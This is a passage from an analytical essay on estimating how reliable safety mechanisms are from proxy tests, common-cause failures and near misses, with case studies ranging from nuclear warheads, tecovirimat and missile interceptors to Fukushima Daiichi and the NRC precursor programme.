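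Combat was also a poor test, because nobody could see the results properly. In 1942 submarines in the Pacific fired 1,442 torpedoes, not all of them Mark 14s, and the Navy credited them with sinking 211 ships. Defense Media Network reports that Japanese records later reduced this to 109. The Navy thought it was using about seven torpedoes for each ship sunk, when the true figure was about 13.

Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in the Pacific, settled the argument with simple tests. His crews fired torpedoes through a net, and the holes showed how deep the torpedoes had run. Later they fired torpedoes at a cliff and dropped dummy warheads onto steel plates. These were proxy tests, since no enemy ship was involved, but a torpedo with the suspected fault could not easily pass them.

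### Nuclear warheads that had passed their tests

The W47 was the warhead of Polaris, the first American ballistic missile launched from submarines. Its designers wanted to prevent an accidental detonation of its conventional explosive from causing a nuclear explosion. A moratorium on nuclear tests from 1958 to 1961 stopped them from developing an inherently safe design, so they added a mechanical safety device that had to move out of the way when the warhead armed. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) recall in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* that similar devices had worked in other weapons and that the designers had every confidence in this one.

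The device then corroded. When staff checked a sample of warheads, the mechanism failed to complete its arming operation in many of them. Miller and colleagues, who worked at the Livermore weapons laboratory, conclude that "a large fraction" of the W47s would have been duds and that the number was rising as the warheads aged. They give no percentage, but later unofficial accounts put the share at half to three-quarters.

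In May 1962 a submarine fired a Polaris missile with a live W47 warhead, which exploded as planned. This was about as realistic as a test of a nuclear missile can be. But the design had been in service for only about two years, so the test could not show what corrosion would do to older warheads. A mechanical check of ageing warheads, with no explosion, was a better test for corrosion damage. When Livermore replaced the part of the warhead that contained the safety device, it did need an explosive test to certify the new design.

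In other cases only a full nuclear test revealed the problem. The W80, a cruise missile warhead, had passed *hydrodynamic tests* even at the lowest temperature it might meet in service. In these tests, engineers set off the conventional explosive without producing a nuclear explosion. When the designers ran a full nuclear test at that temperature, the first stage released a small fraction of the expected energy, too little to set off the second.

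The Los Alamos laboratory had a similar experience with the W52. During the moratorium, it changed the warhead's conventional explosive after two accidents killed six people, and it checked the new design with hydrodynamic tests and computer calculations. Its scientists were so confident in the design that they didn't test it as soon as the moratorium ended. The warhead entered service in April 1962, and when they later tested it, the explosion was too weak to be of military use.

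By Miller and colleagues' count, one-third of the designs deployed after 1958 needed explosive tests to resolve serious problems. In three-quarters of those cases, people found the problem only because explosive testing was continuing. So roughly one design in four had a serious problem that all the other checks had missed, although experts had considered each one adequately tested when it entered service.

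That figure is a useful starting point for judging a warhead that has passed only proxy tests, but it probably overstates the chance of a dud. The problems include safety concerns and reduced yields as well as outright failures. The cases are also not independent, because seven designs shared an unexpected sensitivity to the radioactive ageing of their parts. Miller and colleagues were also arguing for continued testing, which was part of their laboratory's work. Ray Kidder, another Livermore scientist, examined 14 of the problem designs for the same members of Congress. In *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons* (1987), he concluded that the existing warheads deserved high confidence and that rebuilt ones could be trusted without explosive proof tests.

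### Margins and uncertainties

Explosive tests were always too few to establish reliability by counting successes and failures. Miller and colleagues put the usual number at fewer than ten over a weapon's life. Nine tests without a failure would still leave a 95 per cent upper bound of 28 per cent on the chance of failure.

The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992. Its laboratories then developed a method called *quantification of margins and uncertainties*, which relies on computer models, old test data, hydrodynamic tests and inspections. They identify the quantities that must stay within limits for the warhead to work. For each one, the *margin*, M, is the distance between its expected value and the value at which the warhead would fail. The *uncertainty*, U, covers possible errors in both values. The laboratories then calculate

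confidence ratio = M / U

A ratio above 1 means the margin is larger than the estimated uncertainty. Suppose a warhead's first stage should release 10 units of energy and needs to release 7 to set off the second. The margin is 3. If the expected output could be wrong by 1.5 units and the required output by 1, adding the errors gives an uncertainty of 2.5 and a ratio of 1.2. If the errors are independent, an analyst might instead combine them as √(1.5² + 1²), or about 1.8, which gives the same warhead a ratio of about 1.7.

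To turn the ratio into a probability of failure, an analyst has to know what U represents and how the errors are distributed. If the errors follow a bell curve, a ratio of 1 means a 2.3 per cent chance of falling short when U is two standard deviations, and a 16 per cent chance when U is one. Neither figure includes failures that the models leave out.

A committee of the National Academies reviewed the method in 2009. It considered the framework sound and useful but found serious problems in estimating the uncertainties. The models treated some physical processes crudely or not at all, the laboratories had paid too little attention to experiments that could check the models, and there might be failure modes nobody had thought of. The laboratories also differed in how they defined and calculated the terms, and the committee wanted them to document their methods more clearly.

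The possibility of an unknown kind of failure seems to me the hardest of these to deal with. -- 

The W80 illustrates why. Before its cold test, neither the hydrodynamic tests nor the earlier nuclear tests had given the designers reason to expect trouble, so a calculated ratio would presumably have seemed adequate.

Even explosive tests provided almost no evidence about ageing. In the last decade of testing, the laboratories tested one type of stockpiled weapon a year, but the National Academies pointed out in 2002 that nearly all of these were newly built units, so the tests checked production. Ending the tests therefore lost less information about old warheads than it might seem. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) found that the laboratories had since identified and fixed significant problems without explosions, and concluded that a reliable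 stockpile was possible without them. It also reported notable problems in maintaining the facilities and staff needed for this work.

### A smallpox drug tried on mpox

Smallpox no longer circulates, so nobody can test a smallpox drug on patients. One such drug, tecovirimat, blocks a protein that the smallpox virus and its relatives need to spread through the body. The US regulator approved it in 2018 under a rule that accepts animal studies when human trials are impossible. *Human monkeypox*, a medical review, notes that the United States and Canada hold the drug in national stockpiles.

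The European Medicines Agency (EMA) approved the drug in 2022 and reviewed it again four years later. EMA's *Assessment report* (2026) describes the original evidence as four studies of monkeys infected with monkeypox virus and two of rabbits infected with rabbitpox. None of the untreated monkeys survived. According to EMA, 83 per cent survived when treatment began four days after infection, and 50 per cent when it began six days after.

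Monkeypox virus also infects people, causing the disease now called mpox. Outbreaks let researchers test the drug on patients in two large trials in which neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting it.

PALM007 enrolled 597 patients, most of them children, at two sites in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Half received tecovirimat and half a placebo, for 14 days in hospital. The median time until their skin lesions had scabbed or healed was seven days with the drug and eight without. Lesions resolved at a 13 per cent higher rate with the drug (hazard ratio 1.13), but the 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.97 to 1.31 included 1, the value for no effect.

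STOMP studied adults with a milder form of the virus. *Tecovirimat for the Treatment of Mpox* (Zucker, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that 412 people took part, two-thirds of them on the drug, and that 336 counted towards the main result. By day 29, the lesions had resolved in an estimated 83 per cent of patients on tecovirimat and 84 per cent on the placebo. The hazard ratio was 0.98 (interval 0.74 to 1.31). The drug made no substantial difference to severe pain or to how fast the virus cleared. *Mpox in Europe, 2022–2026* reports that two further trials, UNITY and PLATINUM-UK, also found no benefit.

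SIGA, the drug's manufacturer, replies that the patients received it too late. They started treatment a median of six to nine days after their symptoms began, depending on the trial, and by then virus levels in the blood had usually peaked. SIGA argues that the peak comes later relative to the rash in smallpox, so a doctor who recognises the rash could still treat the patient in time. On this view, mpox in people is itself only a proxy for smallpox, and a harder test in one respect because the virus peaks earlier relative to the rash.

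A newer monkey study supports the point about timing. Rössler, Aid and colleagues (2026), in *Early treatment with tecovirimat against mpox disease in cynomolgus macaques*, infected 32 monkeys in four groups of eight. Treatment from day 2 largely prevented progressive lesions, treatment from day 5 reduced them, and treatment from day 9 had little effect. Lesions did not heal sooner even in the groups where the drug worked, so healing time, the main measure in the human trials, may be a poor way to detect a benefit. But the choice of measure can't fully explain the human results, because the trials also found no effect on the virus itself, which early treatment clearly reduced in monkeys.

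SIGA paid for the study, its employees helped design and interpret it, and the staff who counted lesions knew which monkeys had received the drug. The researchers also injected the virus into a vein, which is not how patients catch mpox. They counted days from the injection, while doctors count from a patient's first symptoms, and nobody knows how to convert one count into the other.

The human evidence for early treatment is thin. Among PALM007 patients who started within four days of first symptoms, the hazard ratio was 1.30, with an interval from 0.97 to 1.73. The analysts chose this subgroup after the trial, and the other trials have not confirmed the result. EMA's committee found the explanation plausible but unproven. In March 2026 it recommended that doctors stop using tecovirimat for mpox, while leaving the smallpox approval in place because the diseases and the likely circumstances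 of treatment differ.

That decision is reasonable, since there are few alternatives and the trials raised no new safety concerns. But the mpox results should still lower confidence in the drug somewhat. The monkey studies had predicted a benefit for mpox patients as well, and under the conditions in which doctors actually treated them, no benefit appeared. Suppose an assessor had given an 80 per cent probability that the drug would work against smallpox. She thinks the mpox trials had a 60 per cent chance of failing if it does work, because of the late treatment, and a 95 per cent chance if it doesn't. Her new probability is

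(0.8 × 0.60) / (0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.72

The numbers are invented, but any assessor who thinks failure was more likely with an ineffective drug must revise her estimate in the same direction. She should also pay more attention to whether doctors would recognise smallpox early enough, since most have never seen a case.

Governments are still buying the drug. *SIGA Technologies Expands Its Canadian Footprint With a New TPOXX Contract* (Corbit, 2026) reported on 2 December that Canada had awarded SIGA a contract worth up to $47 million. If smallpox returns, SIGA must run a controlled trial during the outbreak as a condition of the drug's European approval.

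### Readiness scores and COVID-19

A country's defences against a pandemic are too large to test as a whole, so some organisations score them instead. In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index. They used public information to give each of 195 countries a score out of 100, based on its ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on its health system, international commitments and general risks. The United States came first with 83.5, and New Zealand came 35th with 54.

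COVID-19 began spreading within months. The United States eventually recorded more than a million deaths, while New Zealand had almost no excess deaths in the first two years. Early comparisons across countries also seemed to count against the index, since higher-scoring countries tended to report more cases and deaths.

Those comparisons had two large biases. COVID-19 is far more dangerous to old people, and high-scoring countries tend to have older populations. High-scoring countries also tend to detect and report more of their deaths. Suppose the disease kills 2 per cent of people over 65 and 0.05 per cent of everyone else in two countries. In one, 20 per cent of people are over 65, and in the other, 4 per cent. The older country will have 440 deaths per 100,000 people and the younger one 128, although both protect people of the same age equally well. If the younger country also reports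 only a quarter of its deaths, its official figure is 32, and the older country appears to have done almost 14 times worse.

Researchers who tried to correct for this disagreed. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022) compared 177 countries using estimated infections and fatality rates adjusted for age and other factors. It found no meaningful association between preparedness scores and either outcome. Trust in government and in other people was associated with lower infection rates.

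*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality* (Ledesma and colleagues, 2023) reached a more favorable conclusion. It used estimates of excess deaths, which include deaths not attributed to COVID-19, and compared each country's total with the number expected from its age structure. After the study also adjusted for income, countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality. However, the result did not hold with estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths. Some of the researchers had also worked on the index.

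The early finding that prepared countries did worse was probably an artefact of differences in age and reporting. It is less certain that they did better, because that depends on which estimate of excess deaths one trusts. Even the favourable result is an average across countries, and it would have been a poor guide to the United States, which had the highest score but did worse than most other rich countries after allowing for age. The index measured the resources a country had, and gave much less information about whether its leaders would use them or its people would cooperate.

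## Backups in combination, and causes that defeat them together

The Global Health Security Index combined figures for separate capacities into one score for a country. Similarly, outsiders often have to estimate the chance that a whole safety mechanism would work from whatever they can learn about the reliability of its parts, such as a generator, a valve or an interceptor. That chance depends on how the parts are connected and on whether they tend to fail together.

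### Series, parallel and fault trees

Parts are in *series* if the mechanism needs all of them, as with the four steps between an emergency and a rescue. If ten independent parts in series each work 99 per cent of the time, the mechanism works about 90 per cent of the time. Parts are in *parallel* if any one of them is enough, so the mechanism fails only if they all fail. Two independent backups that each fail 1 per cent of the time will both fail, on average, once in 10,000 demands.

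Engineers combine the two arrangements in a *fault tree*, a diagram that starts with the failure of the whole mechanism and works back to its causes. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and an AND gate joins causes that must all occur. Suppose a hospital has two generators, either of which can carry its load, and both supply it through one switchboard. Power fails if the switchboard fails OR if generator A AND generator B fail. With a failure chance of 1 per cent for each generator and 0.1 per cent for the switchboard,

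P(power fails) = 1 − (1 − 0.001) × (1 − 0.01²) ≈ 0.0011

The switchboard accounts for about ten-elevenths of this. A third generator would reduce the total only to about 0.0010.

Multiplying the failure rates of two branches of the tree understates the chance that both fail if the same part appears in both. Suppose two generators start from the same battery, which fails 0.5 per cent of the time. Counting the battery, each generator fails about 1.5 per cent of the time, and squaring that gives about 1 in 4,500. But a dead battery stops both generators, so the true figure is about 1 in 200.

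Someone who knows only how often each of two backups fails can put limits on the chance that both fail together, but can't calculate it. If each fails 1 per cent of the time, they might never fail together, or one might fail whenever the other does, so the chance of a joint failure could be anywhere from 0 to 1 per cent. Multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 10,000, but this assumes that the failures are independent, which requires separate evidence.

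### The beta factor

A *common-cause failure* is one cause that disables several safeguards at once, such as a flood, contaminated fuel or a technician who makes the same mistake on each of them. The simplest way to allow for it is the *beta factor*, β, which is the share of a backup's failures that come from causes disabling the other one too. If each backup fails with probability p, a shared cause disables both with probability βp. Each also fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − β)p, and these separate failures coincide with probability ((1 − β)p)². Together,

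P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If p is 1 per cent and β is 10 per cent, the chance that both backups fail is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 925 demands. That is almost 11 times the chance for two fully independent backups, even though nine-tenths of each backup's failures are still independent. Halving p roughly halves the chance of joint failure, whereas it would cut the chance to a quarter if all failures were independent.

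Where there are plenty of records, analysts estimate β by counting failures. Suppose a fleet of paired backups has had 90 failures of a single backup and 5 events that disabled both. Those 5 events account for 10 of the 100 individual failures, so β is 10 per cent. Even this estimate is rough, because it depends on only 5 events. The 95 per cent interval for β runs from about 3 to 21 per cent, which puts the pair's failure chance between about 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 470.

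Analysts have no failures to count when a mechanism has no record. With the figures above, a shared cause would disable both backups once in 1,000 tests on average, or once in 83 years of monthly testing, and staff who test the backups on different days might not notice even then. Analysts therefore borrow β from other equipment or use a checklist. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, awards points for measures such as physical separation, different designs and trained staff, and converts the total into a β between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and valves. This is useful for comparing two designs, but the conversion is based on engineering judgement.

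The emergency itself can also be the common cause. Suppose one demand in 100 comes with a flood that disables both backups. Their chance of failing together rises from 0.11 to 1.1 per cent, and ordinary tests, however many, would not reveal the increase because they can't include the flood.

### Four interceptors and one warhead

The United States has 44 interceptors in silos in Alaska and California to defend against intercontinental ballistic missiles. Nobody has ever used this system, called Ground-based Midcourse Defense, against an attack. Each interceptor carries a *kill vehicle*, meant to destroy a warhead in space by colliding with it. Because a single interceptor may well miss, the plan is to fire four or five at each object that could be a warhead.

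In the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a panel of physicists counted 20 intercept tests of the system since 1999. The interceptors destroyed the target in 11 of them, or 55 per cent. In the most recent, an interceptor hit an intermediate-range missile (Missile Defense Agency, *FTG-12 (Flight Test Ground-Based Midcourse Defense-12)*, 2023). The 11 successes exclude a 2006 test in which an interceptor struck the target a glancing blow without destroying it. According to Grego (2014), in *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*, the Missile Defense Agency, which develops the system, scores that test as a success. Including it would make the record 12 out of 20.

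If four interceptors each have a 55 per cent chance and fail independently, the chance that at least one hits is

1 − 0.45⁴ ≈ 0.96

If every failure comes from a flaw that all four share, it stays at 55 per cent. The table gives the cases in between. (With failures this common, the short formula is slightly off, so these figures allow for the overlap between shared and separate failures.)

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two interceptors | Four | Eight |
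|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 78% | 92% | 95% |
| 50% | 71% | 77% | 77% |
| 100% | 55% | 55% | 55% |

When half the failures have a common cause, firing eight interceptors instead of four adds almost no protection and uses up the stock twice as fast.

Mostly Missile Defense's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (2012) points out that very high estimates of effectiveness depend on assuming that interceptors fail independently. An early official estimate may have relied on this assumption. According to West Hawaii Today's *Costly missile system has been unreliable*, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer told Congress in 2003 that firing one to three interceptors at each warhead would be effective "in the 90 percent range". Three independent interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of success, would give 91 per cent, though he may have calculated the figure differently. At the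 time, engineers had tested only prototypes.

There is good evidence that some flaws are shared between interceptors. Grego, a physicist who later co-chaired the American Physical Society study, describes two. In one type of kill vehicle, vibration from the thrusters upset the guidance system. The first test of that type didn't reveal the problem because a missing wire made the kill vehicle fail earlier. The problem emerged only when the agency repeated the test. The other was a battery problem that appeared in 2013, under more demanding test conditions, and affected every interceptor in the silos.

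The interceptors also depend on the same radars and on similar software to pick out the warhead from the objects around it. If the system mistakes a decoy for the warhead, all four may go after the decoy. Interceptors fired together also face the same light, angles and countermeasures, whereas the tests took place years apart in varying conditions. Suppose an interceptor has a 95 per cent chance of hitting the warhead in easy conditions and a 15 per cent chance in hard ones, and that half of all attacks are hard. Its average is still 55 per cent, but the chance that at least one of a salvo of four hits is now only 74 per cent, even with no manufacturing flaw.

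A salvo test could provide direct evidence, but there has been only one. Wasserbly's *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says* describes the March 2019 test, in which two interceptors were launched about 50 seconds apart at one target. The first destroyed the warhead, and the second hit a piece of what was left. This showed that the system can control two interceptors at once, but it couldn't show whether the second would have worked as a backup by hitting the warhead if the first had missed.

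### How realistic the tests were

The American Physical Society's panel considers even the 55 per cent too favourable an estimate for a real attack. Only two of the tests used simulated warheads from missiles of intercontinental range. In every successful test, the agency had chosen a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background. When there were decoys, they were much brighter or much dimmer than the warhead, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to use the difference. No test has involved several attacking missiles. With four interceptors for each object, one warhead and ten convincing decoys would use up the entire stock.

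The Missile Defense Agency disputed an earlier edition of the study. In Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against ‘realistic’ ICBM threats* (2022), a spokesman said the agency had run two operationally realistic tests since 2017, using three interceptors against two intercontinental missiles. Both missiles carried countermeasures, and both were destroyed. Officials have also argued over the years that outside studies rely on outdated data because the best information is secret, and that safety rules limit how realistic a test can be. The study's chairman said the panel had all the information it needed for such general questions. Breaking Defense notes that several panel members are known supporters of nuclear arms control.

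Both sides quote the Pentagon's independent tester, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). Its *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, which covers the 2025 fiscal year, concludes that the system "has demonstrated the capability" to defend the country from a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, if all its sensors are available. This supports the agency, but the conclusion includes no estimate of how often the system would succeed. DOT&E also found that tests had included too little variety in countermeasures and numbers of missiles. It said nobody could fully assess the wider missile defence system without a detailed simulation, for which the agency had withdrawn funding. The system attempted no live intercepts that year. In its one flight test, it tracked a target with a new radar and simulated the rest.

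The argument reached a wider public in October 2025 with Kathryn Bigelow's film *A House of Dynamite*, in which two interceptors fail to stop a single missile heading for Chicago and the secretary of defense learns that the chance of success was only 50 per cent. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the Missile Defense Agency had written an internal memo so that the film wouldn't surprise its leaders. According to NewsNation's *Pentagon slams Netflix’s ‘A House of Dynamite’ over defense missile portrayal*, the memo says that the 50 per cent figure was based on earlier prototypes and that the current interceptors have had a "100% accuracy rate" in tests over more than ten years.

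The 100 per cent is correct but rests on four tests, in 2014, 2017, 2019 and 2023. A system with a 50 per cent chance of success in each test would pass four in a row one time in 16, and the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure chance is still 53 per cent. The count also begins just after the last failure, in July 2013, so it had to be perfect. The agency's better argument is that engineers fixed the faults they found, so the early failures should count for less. But the success rate is well below 100 per cent even without the prototypes. By Grego's count, interceptors of the type in the silos had destroyed three targets in seven tests by mid-2014, and the three later successes bring that to six in ten.

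Grego (2025), in *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right*, calls the film's double miss entirely reasonable. If each interceptor had a 55 per cent chance of hitting, two independent interceptors would both miss one time in five. If a shared flaw made them fail together, both would miss nearly half the time. She adds that the film's attack is unrealistically easy to stop, since the missile seems to have no decoys. In a letter to the secretary of defense, the Office of Senator Markey (2025) accused the Pentagon of misrepresenting the results and asked for the full test record and the data behind the 100 per cent claim.

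Officials have been less confident when asking for money to build something new. In April 2026 Marc Berkowitz, the assistant secretary responsible for missile defence policy, called the present defence "very limited" and said it was designed for a small attack from North Korea (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*, 2026). He was defending the Golden Dome, a much larger planned system, so he had a reason to stress the present one's weaknesses. In a statement to the House that month, Collins (2026), the agency's director, reported 100 per cent "availability", which means the system was ready to fire but doesn't measure whether it would hit.

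The agency is also developing a new interceptor to add to the existing 44. It is due in 2030, after flight tests in 2028 and 2029. The GAO, the federal auditor, has criticised the agency for testing the interceptor with simulations that don't fully represent how the military will use it. Defense Daily's *GAO* reported that the auditor had earlier found that only 37 per cent of missile defence flight tests took place on schedule over a decade.

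An outsider could defend any estimate between about 55 and 96 per cent for the chance that four interceptors would stop one missile in conditions like those of the tests. The evidence of shared flaws makes the top of that range hard to believe. The test record doesn't support any estimate for an attack with good decoys.

### The generators at Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. The three reactors that were running shut down automatically, but their fuel still produced heat and needed cooling. The plant's emergency diesel generators started as designed. About 50 minutes later a tsunami roughly 14 metres high flooded the site, where the ground around units 1 to 4 was 10 metres above sea level.

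The plant had 13 generators, at least two for each of its six reactors, and one was out of service for maintenance. After the flood, only one of the other 12 still supplied power. On average, an American generator has about a 0.5 per cent chance of failing to start and carry its load. If two such generators failed independently, both would fail once in 40,000 demands. The failures at this plant were not independent, because most of the generators stood in basements next to the sea. Most also needed seawater pumps for cooling, and those were on even lower ground.

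The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, had varied the design of some of its backup generators. Units 2 and 4 each had an air-cooled generator that needed no seawater, at ground level in a separate building. Both generators survived the wave, but their switchboards were in flooded basements, so their electricity couldn't reach the reactors. The generator that kept working, at unit 6, was also air-cooled, and its switchboard stayed dry. It supplied units 5 and 6, which avoided a meltdown. Those two units also stood on ground three metres higher, so the generator's design was not the only reason they avoided one.

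### The condenser that nobody had seen running

Unit 1 had another safeguard, which needed no pump. In its *isolation condenser*, steam from the reactor flows through tubes in a tank of cold water, turns back into water and returns to the reactor by gravity. The condenser started automatically after the earthquake and cooled the reactor so fast that the operators stopped it. They then controlled the temperature by opening and closing a valve, as their procedures required. The valve happened to be closed when the tsunami arrived.

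The flood also disabled unit 1's batteries. The control panel went dark, and the operators could no longer see the positions of the valves. The condenser's control circuit treated the loss of power as a sign of a broken pipe and signalled the valves to close. The flood had therefore disabled both a safeguard and the instruments that would have shown that it wasn't working.

Staff tried to judge from outside by looking for steam from the vents in the reactor building's wall. A working condenser produces a lot of steam and a loud roar, but this one had not run for decades, and the Japanese government's investigation committee found that none of the operators on duty had ever put it to real use. Some of them saw a little steam and took it as a good sign. In the early evening a few indicator lamps came back on and showed that valves were closed. The operators opened them, saw steam appear and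 then stop, and closed one again because they feared the tank had run dry. The managers in the plant's emergency centre didn't learn of this, and they believed the condenser was cooling the reactor until shortly before midnight, when the fuel had already been melting for hours.

With a correct diagnosis, the managers would have known much earlier that unit 1 had no cooling and that they needed another way to get water in, such as fire engines. The operators might still have been unable to restore the condenser, since some of its valves were inside the containment vessel, where they could not reach them. A drill in which the operators ran the condenser and watched the vents would have taught them what to look for.

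### What an outsider can check

An outsider who can't estimate β can still look for what the backups share. Location is often the easiest to check. A plan of Fukushima Daiichi would have shown that a wave much higher than 10 metres could flood most of the generators at once. TEPCO had prepared for a wave of about 6 metres. In 2008 its engineers calculated that one could reach 15.7 metres, but the company kept this from the regulator until four days before the disaster. Outsiders could still have read a 2002 government assessment, which warned that a large tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off that coast.

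To check for shared power, the outsider has to trace each backup through its switchboard, batteries and cooling to the point where it does its job. Counting only the engines would have made units 2 and 4 look safer than they were. The same check would have shown that the Glória funicular's brakes needed the cable whose failure they were meant to handle.

A backup that runs the same software as the main system will fail on the same inputs. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the main guidance computer and its backup ran the same program, and the same number was too large for both. The backup had already shut down when the main computer failed a fraction of a second later. Writing separate software for the backup helps less than it appears to. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran a million tests on each version. The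 versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, partly because different people made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

A shared supplier can put the same defect into every backup, as the interceptors' batteries show, and so can shared staff. In 1983, mechanics in Miami serviced all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet and left the oil seals off each one. All three engines lost their oil in flight, and the crew restarted one just in time to land. An outsider can ask whether the same team works on all the backups on the same day, and if so, the operator can easily change this.

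Operators may refuse to answer such questions or not know the answers. The outsider should then treat the backups as little better than a single backup, and lower her estimate of joint failure only for the kinds of separation she can confirm.

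## Near misses and partial activations

An outsider who suspects that several backups share a weakness can learn a lot from a case where some failed and one worked. A *near miss* is an event that could have become an accident but didn't, either because a remaining safeguard worked or because of luck. Near misses are much more common than accidents, and they happen under real conditions, which few tests reproduce. But they are hard to interpret. If the third of three safeguards prevents an accident, that is evidence that the third works, but also that the first two are less reliable than people had hoped.

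### Whether a near miss is good news

Suppose that a plant's last safeguard has faced one real demand in 30 years and worked. The record suggests 1/30 of a demand a year, and the rule of succession gives a 1/3 chance that the safeguard fails next time. The estimated accident rate is

1/30 × 1/3 ≈ 1.1% a year

At a second plant of the same age, the last safeguard has faced four demands and worked every time. The estimate there is

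4/30 × 1/6 ≈ 2.2% a year

The second plant's last safeguard has an estimated failure chance of 1/6, compared with 1/3 at the first plant. The second plant still looks twice as dangerous, because its earlier safeguards have failed to stop problems four times as often. With 28 survived demands, the estimated accident risk would be 3.1 per cent, even though the last safeguard's estimated failure chance would be only 1/30.

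More near misses always raise the estimated accident rate in this calculation, but in other models they can lower it. Vicki Bier and Ali Mosleh examined this question in a 1990 paper on the analysis of precursors and near misses. In a simple Bayesian model, the analyst's prior for the demand rate counts as *a* demands already seen, and her prior for the safeguard counts as *w* trials. One survived demand then multiplies her estimate of the demand rate by (a + 1)/a and her estimate of the failure chance by w/(w + 1). The estimated accident rate is the product of the two estimates, so it falls if *a* is larger than *w* and rises if *a* is smaller.

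For example, river records might show 20 floods in 200 years that would have reached a new dam's spillway, while nobody knows anything about the spillway. With a uniform prior, *w* is 2 and the estimated accident rate is 20/200 × 1/2, or 5 per cent a year. If a flood comes the next year and the spillway holds, the estimate falls to 21/201 × 1/3, or about 3.5 per cent. The flood barely changes the estimated flood rate, but the spillway's success lowers its estimated chance of failure from 1/2 to 1/3. By contrast, if a safeguard has had a thousand realistic tests and people had thought its demand rate very low (a = 0.5), a single survived demand almost triples the estimated accident rate.

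The model assumes that the demand rate and the chance of failure are unrelated, but they are often related because the same managers maintain all the safeguards. An analyst who learns that two safeguards failed through neglect should become less confident in the third, even though it worked.

### The American precursor programme

In nuclear engineering, a *precursor* is an event that could have led to an accident. In September 1977, a relief valve at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio opened nine times and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. The reactor was at low power, and the crew noticed the valve in time. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in a reactor from the same manufacturer. The crew misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. An engineer at the manufacturer had warned colleagues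 about this mistake after the Davis-Besse event, but the warning never reached the plant.

In 1978, a committee recommended that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) analyse precursors as they occurred. One reason, according to Coyne's *An Overview of Current Risk-Informed Decision-Making Research Activities* (2024), was doubt about whether the main study of reactor risks had included every route to an accident. The NRC started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979.

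The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how reviewers select events for the program. Plant operators must report certain events to the regulator, and reviewers discard about 85 per cent of these reports at the first screening. They keep emergency shutdowns with complications, losses of grid power, cooling water leaks, safety equipment failures and anything else they think could have damaged the core.

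When an event requires the safety systems to respond, such as a loss of grid power, analysts calculate the conditional probability of core damage. They mark the equipment that failed as failed in a computer model of that plant, built from fault trees. Equipment that worked keeps its usual chance of failing, since it might not have worked. They also estimate whether the crew could have repaired something or found another way to cool the core.

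One observed failure can greatly raise the estimated chance of an accident. Suppose the two backups in the previous section are generators. Each has a 1 per cent chance of failing, and their beta factor is 10 per cent. If both fail, the crew has a one in ten chance of not restoring power in time to prevent core damage. When the grid fails, the chance of core damage is therefore about 0.00108 × 0.1, or 1 in 9,000. If one generator has failed, the chance that the other fails too is 0.00108/0.01, or about 11 per cent, so the conditional probability of core damage rises to about 1 in 90. An analyst who assumed the generators fail independently would estimate 1 in 1,000.

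Equipment may also be broken for months without being needed. Analysts then calculate how much this increased the chance of core damage over that period. If a broken generator raises the rate of core damage from 1 in 100,000 to 5 in 100,000 a year and stays broken for three months, the increase is 4 in 100,000 × 0.25, or 1 in 100,000. Analysts also look for faults that overlapped. In one of the NRC's examples, a reactor shuts down without difficulty, and a cooling pump that wasn't needed during the shutdown fails a test 20 days later. If the pump was already broken on the day of the shutdown, the event was closer to an accident than anyone knew.

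The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page defines a precursor as an event with a conditional probability of core damage of at least 1 in a million. Precursors are important from 1 in 10,000 and significant from 1 in 1,000. For events that put a demand on the safety systems, the precursor threshold also depends on the plant and can be higher. A 2024 transformer fire at Waterford in Louisiana had a probability of 6 in a million but was not a precursor, because the threshold there was 18 in a million. A loss of grid power at South Texas was a precursor at 4 in a million. Simply counting precursors across different plants can therefore be misleading.

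The programme's recent results are reassuring on the whole. Operators submitted 165 reports in 2024 (Hunter, 2025, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). Analysts examined 24 of them closely and found nine precursors, and a tenth came from an inspection. The 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 were the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Only four significant precursors have occurred since 1990, the most recent in 2002, when inspectors found that corrosion had eaten into the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse.

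Hunter takes the lack of an increasing trend as a sign that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight are working. This evidence is weaker than it looks from the count alone, because two of the 74 precursors account for about 65 per cent of the total risk. A third event of that size would have raised the total risk substantially while adding only one to the count. Sixteen precursors in the latest three years also involved failures of emergency diesel generators, which equals the highest number in the programme's history.

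### Adding up precursors

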